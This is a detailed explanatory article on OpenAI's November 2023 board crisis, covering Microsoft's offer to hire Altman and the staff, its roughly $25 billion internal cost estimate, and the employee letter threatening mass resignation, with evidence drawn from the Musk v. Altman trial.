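# OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis and Microsoft's offer to hire its staff

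## OpenAI, Microsoft and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. At about noon on Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled it fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, responded by offering to hire Altman and his staff, and nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to accept. Late the following Tuesday, the board agreed to have Altman back, and the move to Microsoft never took place.

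Much of this follows from an unusual feature of OpenAI in 2023: its investors had almost no formal say over who ran it.

### A nonprofit board above a company with investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's leaders came to think that an ordinary nonprofit could not raise enough money to pay for the vast computing power needed to train large AI models. In 2019 they kept the nonprofit and created a capped-profit company under it, which could take investors' money but limited their returns to a set amount.

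The cap was loose. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that July that it was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it would constrain anybody much. GeekWire found the email among court exhibits. OpenAI differed from an ordinary start-up in who controlled it. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled a for-profit company, which controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company that ran the business. A holding company that belonged to employees and various investors owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft owned a minority stake, but none of these owners chose the nonprofit's directors.

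The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to its investors. In announcing the firing, OpenAI (2023) said the board's "fundamental governance responsibility" was to advance that mission, that most directors were independent, and that the independent directors held no equity. The board could in principle make a decision that cost investors billions, or even left the company much smaller, and still be doing its job.

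Under OpenAI's bylaws, which dated from January 2016, a majority of the directors could remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left before the autumn of 2023 and had not been replaced: the investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. Six remained: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Four votes were therefore enough to remove Altman. If the three empty seats had been filled, his opponents would have needed five.

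### What Microsoft had paid for

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI began with an agreement, announced in November 2016, that OpenAI would run its research mainly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. When Altman asked for much more computing in 2017, Microsoft's cloud executives refused because of the cost. By 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had compared the company's ability to train AI models with Google's and written in an email that he was "very, very worried". Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but the chief executive, Satya Nadella, sided with Scott and backed OpenAI's research into large language models.

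By the autumn of 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, in three main steps. In July 2019 it agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, and got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which neither company made public until January 2023. That same month Microsoft announced a further $10 billion, part of it in computing credits.

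Microsoft's investment gave it influence over OpenAI well before the crisis. Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive who later became chief technology officer, wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people in the company cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that figure before the next investment. Murati confirmed under oath that Altman had linked the target to Microsoft's continued funding, and GeekWire reports that OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response.

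Microsoft's formal powers were narrower. It had no seat on the nonprofit board, and Michael Wetter, who worked on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that it had "zero voting rights" there. It could, however, veto certain decisions by the capped-profit company. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions required the consent of a majority of the limited partners (investors who do not manage the partnership), measured by money contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money, so no majority was possible without it.

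The veto gave Microsoft substantial power over mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. (That conversion, completed in October 2025, ended the structure described here and left the nonprofit with a minority of the shares.) But the veto did not cover replacing a chief executive, and the rights that GeekWire describes gave Microsoft no way to block or reverse Altman's firing. Anything Microsoft did that weekend to bring him back or hire him did not rely on those rights.

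### The November crisis, day by day

All times below are Pacific. Several turning points came late in the evening, when it was already the next day on the American east coast and in Europe, which is probably why many accounts date Microsoft's announcement to the 20th and Altman's return to the 22nd.

- Thursday 16 November, evening: Four of the six directors (Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner) told Murati what they were about to do. They had chosen her as interim chief executive, and she had less than a day to prepare.
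- Friday 17 November: At noon the board told Altman and published its statement at once. Murati had called Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Nobody had consulted Microsoft. OpenAI's staff gathered for a meeting at 2 p.m. Later that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, Brockman quit. By night Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers had resigned too.
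- Saturday 18 November: Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ the people leaving OpenAI. Scott told colleagues in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate a return. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive in Murati's place. That night Nadella announced publicly that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.
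- Monday 20 November: OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter telling it to resign and reinstate Altman, or they might leave for Microsoft. In the end 745 of about 770 employees signed. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier, was one of them, and he apologised in public for his part in it.
- Tuesday 21 November: Altman negotiated with the remaining directors through Shear and discussed possible new ones with Microsoft's executives. Late that night OpenAI announced that he would return as chief executive under a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive; Larry Summers, the economist; and D'Angelo, the one director to stay on.

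From the firing to the announcement took about four and a half days, two of them a weekend.

The board fired Altman but not Brockman, although the two are often said to have been fired together. It removed Brockman as chairman and took away his board seat, but it wanted to keep him as an employee. OpenAI announced that he would stay in his role and report to the new chief executive, but he resigned a few hours later. This matters when judging how real the later threats to leave were. Unlike Altman, Brockman, Pachocki and the other researchers who left on Friday gave up jobs they could have kept, and they did so two days before Microsoft made any public offer.

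### The board's reason

The board wrote in its statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It gave no example, so employees and investors had to judge the board's decision that weekend based on little more than that phrase.

The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the best documented of the instances described in later testimony. Toner and McCauley both testified that they had no advance notice and learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner was less surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed", but she thought the launch showed that OpenAI's procedures for decisions affecting the mission were inadequate. Altman conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about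 this particular release, but said that ChatGPT was a "research preview" built on existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

Toner made broader charges outside court in May 2024, saying that Altman had also not told the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. But a review that the new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale had concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding is limited, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when nothing compels it to. OpenAI also released no written report from which outsiders could judge the evidence.

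### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what is known about these days beyond the 2023 press reports comes from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its first years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of abandoning the nonprofit mission for profit, and also named Microsoft as a defendant. The case revealed private messages between Nadella and Altman, internal Microsoft emails, and depositions (sworn questioning before trial).

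Musk's side chose the early batch of these documents. GeekWire, whose reporters went through more than 200 of them before the trial, describes them as "a partial record selected to support his claims". The chronology above is still fairly safe, because a timestamped text message is good evidence of what its sender wrote and when, whoever filed it. The documents are weaker evidence of how much sway Microsoft had. Musk was accusing Microsoft of helping OpenAI to betray its purpose, so his lawyers had good reason to file messages in which Microsoft's executives look powerful, and little reason to file any in which OpenAI ignored them. Redactions hide some names, including those of people considered for the new board. The depositions are also imperfect evidence, because the witnesses were describing old events and most had a reputation or a legal position to protect.

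Opposing lawyers questioned some of these people at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, which helps. But the trial covered less than the original complaint. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before it began, and only two of the 26 claims he had brought in November 2024 went forward (Fortune, 2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also ruled that the danger of advanced AI to human survival was outside the scope of the case. The testimony therefore probably covers money and control more fully than safety.

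The verdict in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft did not establish whether the companies had behaved properly or whose account of November 2023 was true. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of OpenAI's mission failed for the same reason (SFist, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, and did not decide the allegations themselves.

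Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court in Oakland had yet to resolve whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law. On 1 July, MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor of Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment". Nine days later, Swift and Wilts (2026) wrote in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could get those claims heard. They doubted that the claims would get far, given the judge's scepticism and the defence Microsoft had already offered at trial.

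## What Microsoft offered: a new subsidiary and matched pay

Microsoft first responded publicly to the firing on the Friday by promising that nothing would change. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) wrote that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and remained committed "to Mira and the team", meaning Murati, the new interim chief executive. He did not mention Altman. Microsoft's offer to hire Altman took shape in private over the weekend, and its executives widened it in public from Sunday night to Tuesday.

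### From "one idea" to a public promise

Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning, hoping to speak to him. Altman was busy on a call with the board. "Call when done," Nadella wrote. "I have one idea." He presumably meant the new subsidiary, because Microsoft's lawyers had drawn one up by that evening, but he did not put the idea in writing.

At 8:25 p.m. Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith wrote that the papers for a company called Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence) were ready to file when the Secretary of State's office in Washington State opened on Monday morning. Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and take the other steps needed to get it running. He added that Microsoft would go ahead if it came to that. Altman answered "kk", according to GeekWire.

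The board had told Altman at noon on Friday, so Smith's message reached him 32 hours and 25 minutes after the firing, and a little under 13 hours after Nadella's first text that morning. According to The American Bazaar's account of Nadella's trial testimony, Microsoft finished the legal work within 24 hours. Both could be true, since the timestamp shows only when Nadella passed the message on, and the lawyers may have finished by noon on Saturday, but the 32-hour figure is the one supported by a document. In either case, the lawyers had finished only the paperwork. Under the filing plan Smith described, the company could not exist before Monday morning, nearly three days after the firing.

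Late on Sunday night, after the board had chosen Shear over Altman, Nadella announced that Microsoft would bring in Altman, Brockman and unnamed colleagues of theirs to run "a new advanced AI research team" (Axios, *Microsoft hires Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to lead new AI research*, 2023). He also wrote to Altman on X about the founders Microsoft had previously brought in, at GitHub, Mojang Studios and LinkedIn. Altman responded to the announcement with "The mission continues" (Robison, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, 2023).

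Nadella announced less than people soon assumed. He mentioned no sum of money and no subsidiary, and by "colleagues" he might have meant only a dozen people. Yet in their letter to the board on Monday, OpenAI's staff already referred to "the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary run by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman". Fortune (2023), which quoted the letter, noted that Microsoft had not commented on any plan to hire the whole company. The staff had presumably heard more in private than Microsoft had published.

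Later on Monday, in an interview for On With Kara Swisher (2023), a podcast by the technology journalist Kara Swisher, Nadella agreed that Microsoft had promised jobs to OpenAI's employees and said the promise covered "anyone who wants to join us". He said the new unit would work much as GitHub did, as a team inside Microsoft with its own identity and culture. When Swisher asked how much money it would get, he replied that he did not have to discuss that with her because the unit would be inside Microsoft.

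Microsoft's public offer first included pay on Tuesday, when Microsoft's Kevin Scott addressed OpenAI's staff on X. He wrote that he had seen their petition and that "if needed, you have a role at Microsoft that matches your compensation". The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign* reported the post. Other companies were also recruiting by then. CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says* mentioned approaches from executives at Salesforce and Nvidia.

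Scott's sentence left the terms unclear. Newsio (2023), reposting a CNBC report, noted that nobody yet knew whether the offer carried conditions. Scott also did not define "compensation", which for an OpenAI researcher could mean salary alone or salary plus a stake in one of the most valuable start-ups in the world. The second might be worth many times the first, so anyone deciding whether to resign would have wanted the terms in a contract.

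### Whether anybody joined

Some of the press treated the hiring as done. Axios reported that Microsoft "has hired" the two men, and Robison described them as Microsoft's newest employees. Nadella was much vaguer when interviewers pressed him on Monday. Jon Fortt of CNBC (2023) opened by asking whether Altman was going to be a Microsoft employee. Without confirming it, Nadella said he wanted Altman and Brockman to have "a fantastic home if they're not going to be in OpenAI", and that he was "open to both options" for the staff. According to Fortune (2023), he also demurred when Bloomberg's interviewer asked whether Altman was technically an employee then.

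Warren, a correspondent at The Verge, reported that Altman did not yet appear in Microsoft's corporate directory. This is weak evidence that Altman had not signed, because a company can take days to list a new hire. Nadella's repeated evasions in interviews are stronger evidence, because he had good reason to reassure customers and shareholders by confirming that Altman had signed.

On the night of his return, Altman wrote that "when i decided to join msft on sun evening," it was clearly the best path for him and the team. Microsoft added the post to its page of statements. Altman was describing a decision rather than a signed contract, and by Tuesday he was again negotiating with OpenAI's directors. Neither GeekWire's account of the exhibits nor the trial coverage mentions an employment agreement for Altman or Brockman. Almost certainly, neither man became a Microsoft employee. The evidence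 on Brockman is thinner because the interviewers asked mainly about Altman, but Nadella's statement on Tuesday night placed both men back at OpenAI.

The legal status of Microsoft RAI Inc. is less clear. GeekWire describes papers ready for filing but does not report that Microsoft filed them. The American Bazaar writes that Microsoft never used the plan, which could be true whether or not the company was registered. Microsoft had a motive to file on Monday, having just announced the team that the company was meant to house. Still, the published evidence shows only that Microsoft prepared the subsidiary, not that it registered it. Registration alone would have produced an empty company, because Smith's message described the money and all the practical arrangements as steps to follow afterwards.

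### The $25 billion estimate

Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion. According to GeekWire, this was enough to match the employees' compensation and their unvested equity, the promised share in the company's value that they would lose by leaving OpenAI before a set date. Microsoft expected to have to replace that equity.

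Reports of Nadella's trial testimony give different figures. The American Bazaar gives nearly $25 billion. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reported that Nadella acknowledged offering to pay "up to $29 billion" to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. Perhaps $25 billion was the central estimate and $29 billion the ceiling, but neither report explains the gap. "Offering" also sounds firmer than Microsoft's public statements. Neither Nadella nor Scott named a total in public, so the figure looks more like an internal budget than a bid.

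A planned tender offer, in which employees would sell equity to outside investors, would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

| | At $25 billion | At $29 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average per employee (770 staff) | $32 million | $38 million |
| Share of the planned $86 billion valuation | 29% | 34% |
| Multiple of Microsoft's $13 billion commitment | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Salaries can explain only a small part of the $25 billion. If Microsoft had budgeted $1 million a year in cash for each of the 770 employees for four years, that would have come to about $3.1 billion, leaving nearly 90% of the total to replace equity.

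This is also why the average of $32 million is a poor guide to what any one person would have received. Start-ups usually give larger stakes to senior people and to those who join early, when the company is worth little and the risk is high. A researcher who had been at OpenAI since 2019 and a recruiter hired in the autumn of 2023 would have held very different amounts. If, for illustration, a tenth of the staff accounted for half of the total, those 77 people would have averaged about $162 million each and the other 693 about $18 million. The $32 million was also not a year's pay, because unvested equity normally comes due over several years. Microsoft would probably have spread its replacement the same way, since paying it all at once would have given nobody a reason to stay.

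How Microsoft reached the figure is unknown. Neither GeekWire nor the trial reports specify how many people it assumed, what value it put on OpenAI, how many years of pay it counted, or whether it meant to pay in cash or its own shares. If the estimate covered only the few hundred people Microsoft most wanted, the average per person would be far higher than the table shows.

The size of the total is a little puzzling. At a valuation of $86 billion, $25 billion for unvested equity alone would mean that employees were still waiting to receive more than a quarter of the company's value, even though Microsoft and other investors also had large claims on it. No published document establishes the reason, but Microsoft may have been counting vested equity as well. Employees who resign can generally keep what has already vested, but if nearly all of them resign together, their stake is in a company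 with almost no staff. The American Bazaar's description of the estimate includes the "equity expectations" staff already had at OpenAI, which could cover vested equity. Microsoft may also have added something to attract undecided employees, or valued OpenAI at more than $86 billion.

Swisher suggested to Nadella that he might have got OpenAI "for free" if all its employees came over. Nadella rejected the idea that Microsoft was trying to get something for nothing, and the estimate supports him, because Microsoft expected to pay $25 billion, nearly twice what it had committed to OpenAI in four years. That would still have been much cheaper than buying the whole company at $86 billion. Investors, who did not know about the $25 billion, seem to have liked the idea. According to the introduction to Swisher's interview, the news of Altman's hiring added $56 billion to Microsoft's market value.

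### Nadella's reasons

Nadella gave fairly consistent explanations for the offer in interviews that Monday, in his deposition and at trial in May 2026. He was bluntest about competition. Hiring OpenAI's people was "definitely not my preferred thing", he said in the deposition, but the worst outcome would have been for them to leave and "go to our competition". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* lists the competitors he named at trial as a new company founded by Altman and Brockman, Google, and Musk's own xAI. In their live trial coverage for The Verge, Field and Lopatto quoted him as saying that the trouble began as "a bunch of people leaving" and that those people then started "talking about creating a new company". He also worried about recruiters hiring away employees one at a time, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies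 in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

Microsoft also had to reassure customers that its Copilot assistants, which were built on OpenAI's models, would keep working. Nadella told Swisher that he did not want any customer to worry if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, because Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the rights to carry on. He repeated the message on CNBC. Microsoft had shareholders to consider too, though Nadella did not give them as a reason for the offer. Robison pointed out that the board's refusal to take Altman back could have caused a disastrous fall in Microsoft's shares when the market opened on Monday morning. Nadella made his announcement a few hours before the opening.

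If Microsoft could keep innovating "without a blip" whatever happened to OpenAI, as he assured customers, it is hard to see why OpenAI's staff were worth $25 billion. He was most likely talking about two different things: selling products based on the models Microsoft already had, and developing the next generation of models, which depended on the people who knew how to build them. He partly conceded this to Swisher when he said that what mattered in the end was "the human capital of any organization".

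Nadella also said he would have preferred OpenAI to survive. He told Swisher that he had been happy all weekend for Altman to go back. Atkins reported that at the trial, Nadella denied having demanded that the board reinstate Altman. He testified that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees", because a mass departure would be very bad for both companies. Microsoft had made its largest investment in OpenAI less than a year earlier, and Piedmont Exedra reported that Nadella testified he wanted to protect it.

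Nadella's testimony calls for some caution because Microsoft was a defendant and had an interest in its chief executive appearing as a worried partner with no agenda of his own. But he had said much the same in November 2023, before Musk sued, and Microsoft's conduct mostly fits his account. Smith's message and Scott's post were both conditional, and Microsoft did not visibly resist Altman's return once OpenAI was willing to take him back.

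Microsoft promised every OpenAI employee a job at the same pay, which made resigning much less risky, whatever Nadella intended. A partner whose only aim was to help the board keep its staff would hardly have made that promise. More plausibly, Nadella wanted Altman's team to stay together somewhere Microsoft had a claim on its work, and cared less about whether that was at OpenAI or Microsoft. He came close to saying so in the television interview covered in Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Signals Willingness to Have Altman Rejoin OpenAI*: "Irrespective of where Sam is, he's working with Microsoft."

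## The employee letter and whether its signers would have gone

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees mattered only if they would accept it. The main evidence that they would is the letter that nearly all of them signed on Monday 20 November. None of them had to act on it, because Altman was back the next night.

### What the staff wrote

The signers complained mainly about how the board had acted, and did not argue that Altman had been candid. They wrote that the way the directors fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board had "undermined our mission and company" and shown they were not competent to oversee OpenAI. In passages quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, they said that OpenAI's executives had asked many times for specific facts, but the board had "never provided any written evidence". They also said that the executives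 had worked "around the clock" on a settlement, and that the board had then replaced Murati as interim chief executive within two days of appointing her. CNN's copy of the letter, reported on by Fung, also accused the directors of "negotiating in bad faith".

The letter's most damaging charge was that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever largely confirmed this in his October 2025 deposition, recalling that Toner had said something to that effect and had put it even more directly. He also gave context that the signers had left out. The executives had just told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner was disputing the second point. That was a defensible position for a director whose duty was to the mission rather than the company,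 but it must have sounded indifferent to people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

The signers then threatened to leave, loosely at first and then firmly. According to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new subsidiary. Two sentences later they wrote, "We will take this step imminently, unless all current board members resign". They also wanted the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and to reinstate Altman and Brockman.

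News reports made the threat look stronger or weaker depending on which sentence they quoted. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quoted "may choose to resign", while Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, quoted "will take this step imminently". Both quotations are accurate, and together they amount to a conditional promise to leave, with no date. Signers had not yet resigned by signing, and they would have broken no agreement by coming to work on Wednesday.

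In the letter, the signers wrote that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Nadella did not publicly confirm this until later that day, and Microsoft made no public promise about pay until Tuesday, when nearly everybody had already signed. Some may have heard about pay privately, but most were probably threatening to take jobs whose terms they had not seen.

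### From 505 signatures to about 750

The staff gathered the first several hundred names quickly. The page for The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* shows the headline on Nadella's announcement at 12:17 a.m. on Monday and the headline on the staff's threat to quit at 6:49 a.m. The finished letter mentions the new Microsoft subsidiary, so its writers must have completed it overnight.

Swisher posted that 505 of 700 employees had signed the letter, a count Tech Monitor reproduced. Silicon Republic found 599 signatures on a published copy, and The Decoder reported about 650 out of 770. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) put the count above 700 by mid-afternoon Pacific time. It had reached 747 out of 770 by the end of the day, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

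Most of these figures are compatible, because people kept signing all day and outlets reported the count at different times. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave "at least 725" on Tuesday, which is consistent with Monday night's higher figure. Early reports also put the total staff at 700, probably as a round number, while later ones put it at about 770. With a staff of 770, Swisher's 505 signers were 66% of the total rather than 72%.

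Sources differ slightly on the final number of signatures. The usual figure is 745, the Financial Times reported 747, and Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, wrote of more than 750. Late signatures or duplicates could explain the difference. The Associated Press could not confirm that every name belonged to an employee (*Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer), but an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the board had received the letter. By any of the three figures, about 97% of the staff signed and around 20 to 25 people did not.

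### Two signers who had helped to make the case against Altman

Murati signed first, even though she had supplied most of the screenshots in the 52-page memo about Altman's conduct that Sutskever sent to the independent directors before the firing. At the trial, she affirmed that Altman had pitted executives against one another and undermined her (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). She had still wanted him to stay as chief executive, and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. She said OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart."

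Toner's account of Murati is much harsher. She testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" of the board after the firing. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She also testified that Murati had shown no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the firing.

Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and had considered removing him for at least a year. He said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to cheer, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". On Monday he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", and he signed the letter demanding that every director resign, himself included. The Irish Times noted that he did not say he would quit the board. According to Fortune (2026), he testified at the trial that he had signed to try to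 keep the company from being destroyed.

Signers of the letter did not necessarily trust Altman. Murati and Sutskever, who both signed, had held serious concerns about him but still concluded that removing him would wreck OpenAI.

Altman also knew about the letter before the directors received it. He and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and in one he asked whether it was time to send it to the board. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". She was more hopeful a few hours later, when she texted Microsoft's Kevin Scott that the board was close to resigning and gave as her reason that Sutskever had "signed our petition". The employees' anger was still real, but the letter was part of the negotiation from the start.

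### Why people signed

Many employees showed their loyalty to Altman and Brockman before Microsoft had made any public offer. On Saturday night most of the staff publicly backed the two men, according to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, which called it "the night of a hundred hearts" after the emoji that employees posted. Many also posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed the letter, wrote on X that "this is not a civil war" and that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Posting a heart required no sacrifice, so this is good evidence of what employees wanted but weak evidence of what they would have given up for it.

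The board's silence made it easy to side with Altman. Employees knew him, but most of them presumably did not know the directors, who had given only one vague phrase as an explanation. Even Emmett Shear, the chief executive the board had just appointed, wrote that it had handled the process and communications "very badly". He promised to hire an independent investigator and produce a report within 30 days, but the staff did not wait for it.

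The complaint about evidence applies less to Murati, the first signer, than to the people who signed after her. She texted Altman on Sunday night that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". The signers' claim that the board had given no *written* evidence may still have been true, but Murati had heard the reasons aloud and had provided some of the underlying documents herself. The other employees had not heard the reasons from either the board or Murati.

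Social pressure is harder to measure. The Irish Times, citing people familiar with the situation, reported that staff had pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change his position. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Most of this is second-hand, and both women had an interest in explaining the revolt as something other than a judgement on their decision. Even so, social pressure probably contributed to 97% of the company signing. OpenAI's most senior remaining executive had signed first, copies with the names were circulating, and by Monday night the employees who had not signed could have fit in one meeting room.

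Employees also had a large financial reason to want Altman back.

### The share sale at $86 billion

OpenAI was privately held, so its employees could not freely sell their equity. They depended on occasional tender offers, and one was under way when the board fired Altman. The investment firm Thrive Capital, possibly with others, had offered to buy employees' equity at an $86 billion valuation, and the offer was due to end at the beginning of December. The investors had not yet wired the money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

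An employee who owned one ten-thousandth of OpenAI had equity worth $8.6 million at that price. If the sale failed, the employee would still own the equity but would have no buyer. If the next investors valued the company at half as much, the equity would lose $4.3 million on paper. If nearly everybody left for Microsoft, the equity might be worth very little.

This gave employees a strong reason to sign and a much weaker reason to leave. Signing helped bring Altman back, and his return would probably save the sale, which did go ahead afterwards. Carrying out the threat to leave would have ended the sale. Fortune pointed out that employees had "a lot to lose" if Altman went to Microsoft. Matching their pay and equity, which Microsoft estimated would cost $25 billion, was supposed to make up for this, but no employee had a contract for any of it on Monday.

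Money did not influence everyone in the same way. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not been concerned on the Saturday about losing his equity. This is one person's recollection, and his lawyer would not let him say how much the equity was worth. But his stated reason for signing is consistent with his having helped to start the crisis at some risk to that equity. A typical employee's motives are impossible to separate, because loyalty, fear for the company and self-interest were all reasons to sign.

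### Why the threat grew stronger with each name

Most employees who threatened to quit on their own would have risked a lot and achieved nothing. They risked very little by signing a joint threat to leave only if the board refused to give way. If the board gave in, nobody had to move, and if it refused, every signer could wait and see what the others did. The number of signers also protected them, because the board could not have punished all 745 and kept the company running.

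An invented example shows why the number of signers matters so much. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and a job there is worth 10 points to each of them if everyone stays. Its value falls by one point for every ten who leave. A rival offers everyone a job worth 6 points. No one would leave alone, since that means giving up 10 points for 6. But once more than 40 people have left, the old job is worth less than 6, and the others would do better to leave too.

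Now suppose some of them sign a letter threatening to go:

| Signatures | Share of signers who must really leave before the others do better to follow |
|---|---|
| 30 | Impossible: if all 30 left, the old job would still be worth 7 |
| 50 | More than 80% |
| 95 | More than 42% |

With 95 names, the threat is credible even if half the signers are bluffing. The same person might sensibly stay if few colleagues were leaving but go if most were. Departures would therefore tend either to stop early or to keep growing, and a result in between would not last long.

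OpenAI's actual tipping point is unknown. It was probably lower than a head count suggests, because some people had more influence on their colleagues' decisions than others, and the company had already lost Altman, Brockman and its head of research. On the other hand, the value of Microsoft's offer was unclear, whereas everyone in the example knows exactly what the rival job is worth.

Employees had the same reason to sign the letter whether they were ready to resign that afternoon or would never have worked at Microsoft. This made the letter powerful, but it also makes the signatures a poor measure of how many would have gone.

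### Whether they would have gone to Microsoft

Some people were certainly willing to leave OpenAI. Brockman, Pachocki and others resigned on Friday, and when the board appointed Shear on Sunday night, dozens more employees reportedly announced that they were quitting. These actions are better evidence of willingness to leave than the letter, because each person acted without waiting for 700 others.

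Even Altman treated going to Microsoft as second best. In his texts to Murati on Sunday, he called the alternative to a deal with the board "plan b". In a message OpenAI published after his return, he thanked Microsoft's executives for being ready to welcome everybody "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal". Employees told reporters afterwards that many of them had not wanted to work at Microsoft at all. Those accounts are somewhat less reliable because they came after the danger had passed, when employees risked nothing by sounding attached to OpenAI. But they are consistent with the letter, in which the signers presented moving to Microsoft only as what would happen if the board refused their demands.

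Murati seems to have doubted that everyone would accept Microsoft's offer. On Monday morning, after Nadella had announced that he would hire Altman and his colleagues, she asked him for a public statement that would bring the team together, saying "It's very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk). If she had thought her researchers would all go to Microsoft, she would have had little reason to worry about Google.

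Researchers had other places to go. An investor in OpenAI told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" its staff. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the full cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned, and asked applicants to email him directly. He extended the offer to employees whose US visas might depend on their jobs. Recruits would have joined a team working on Einstein, Salesforce's AI product. Before that Monday, the company had been advertising four jobs and two internships for it. Mustafa Suleyman, whose start-up Inflection was building its own models, posted "Come run with us!" People at Meta and Nvidia also advertised openings.

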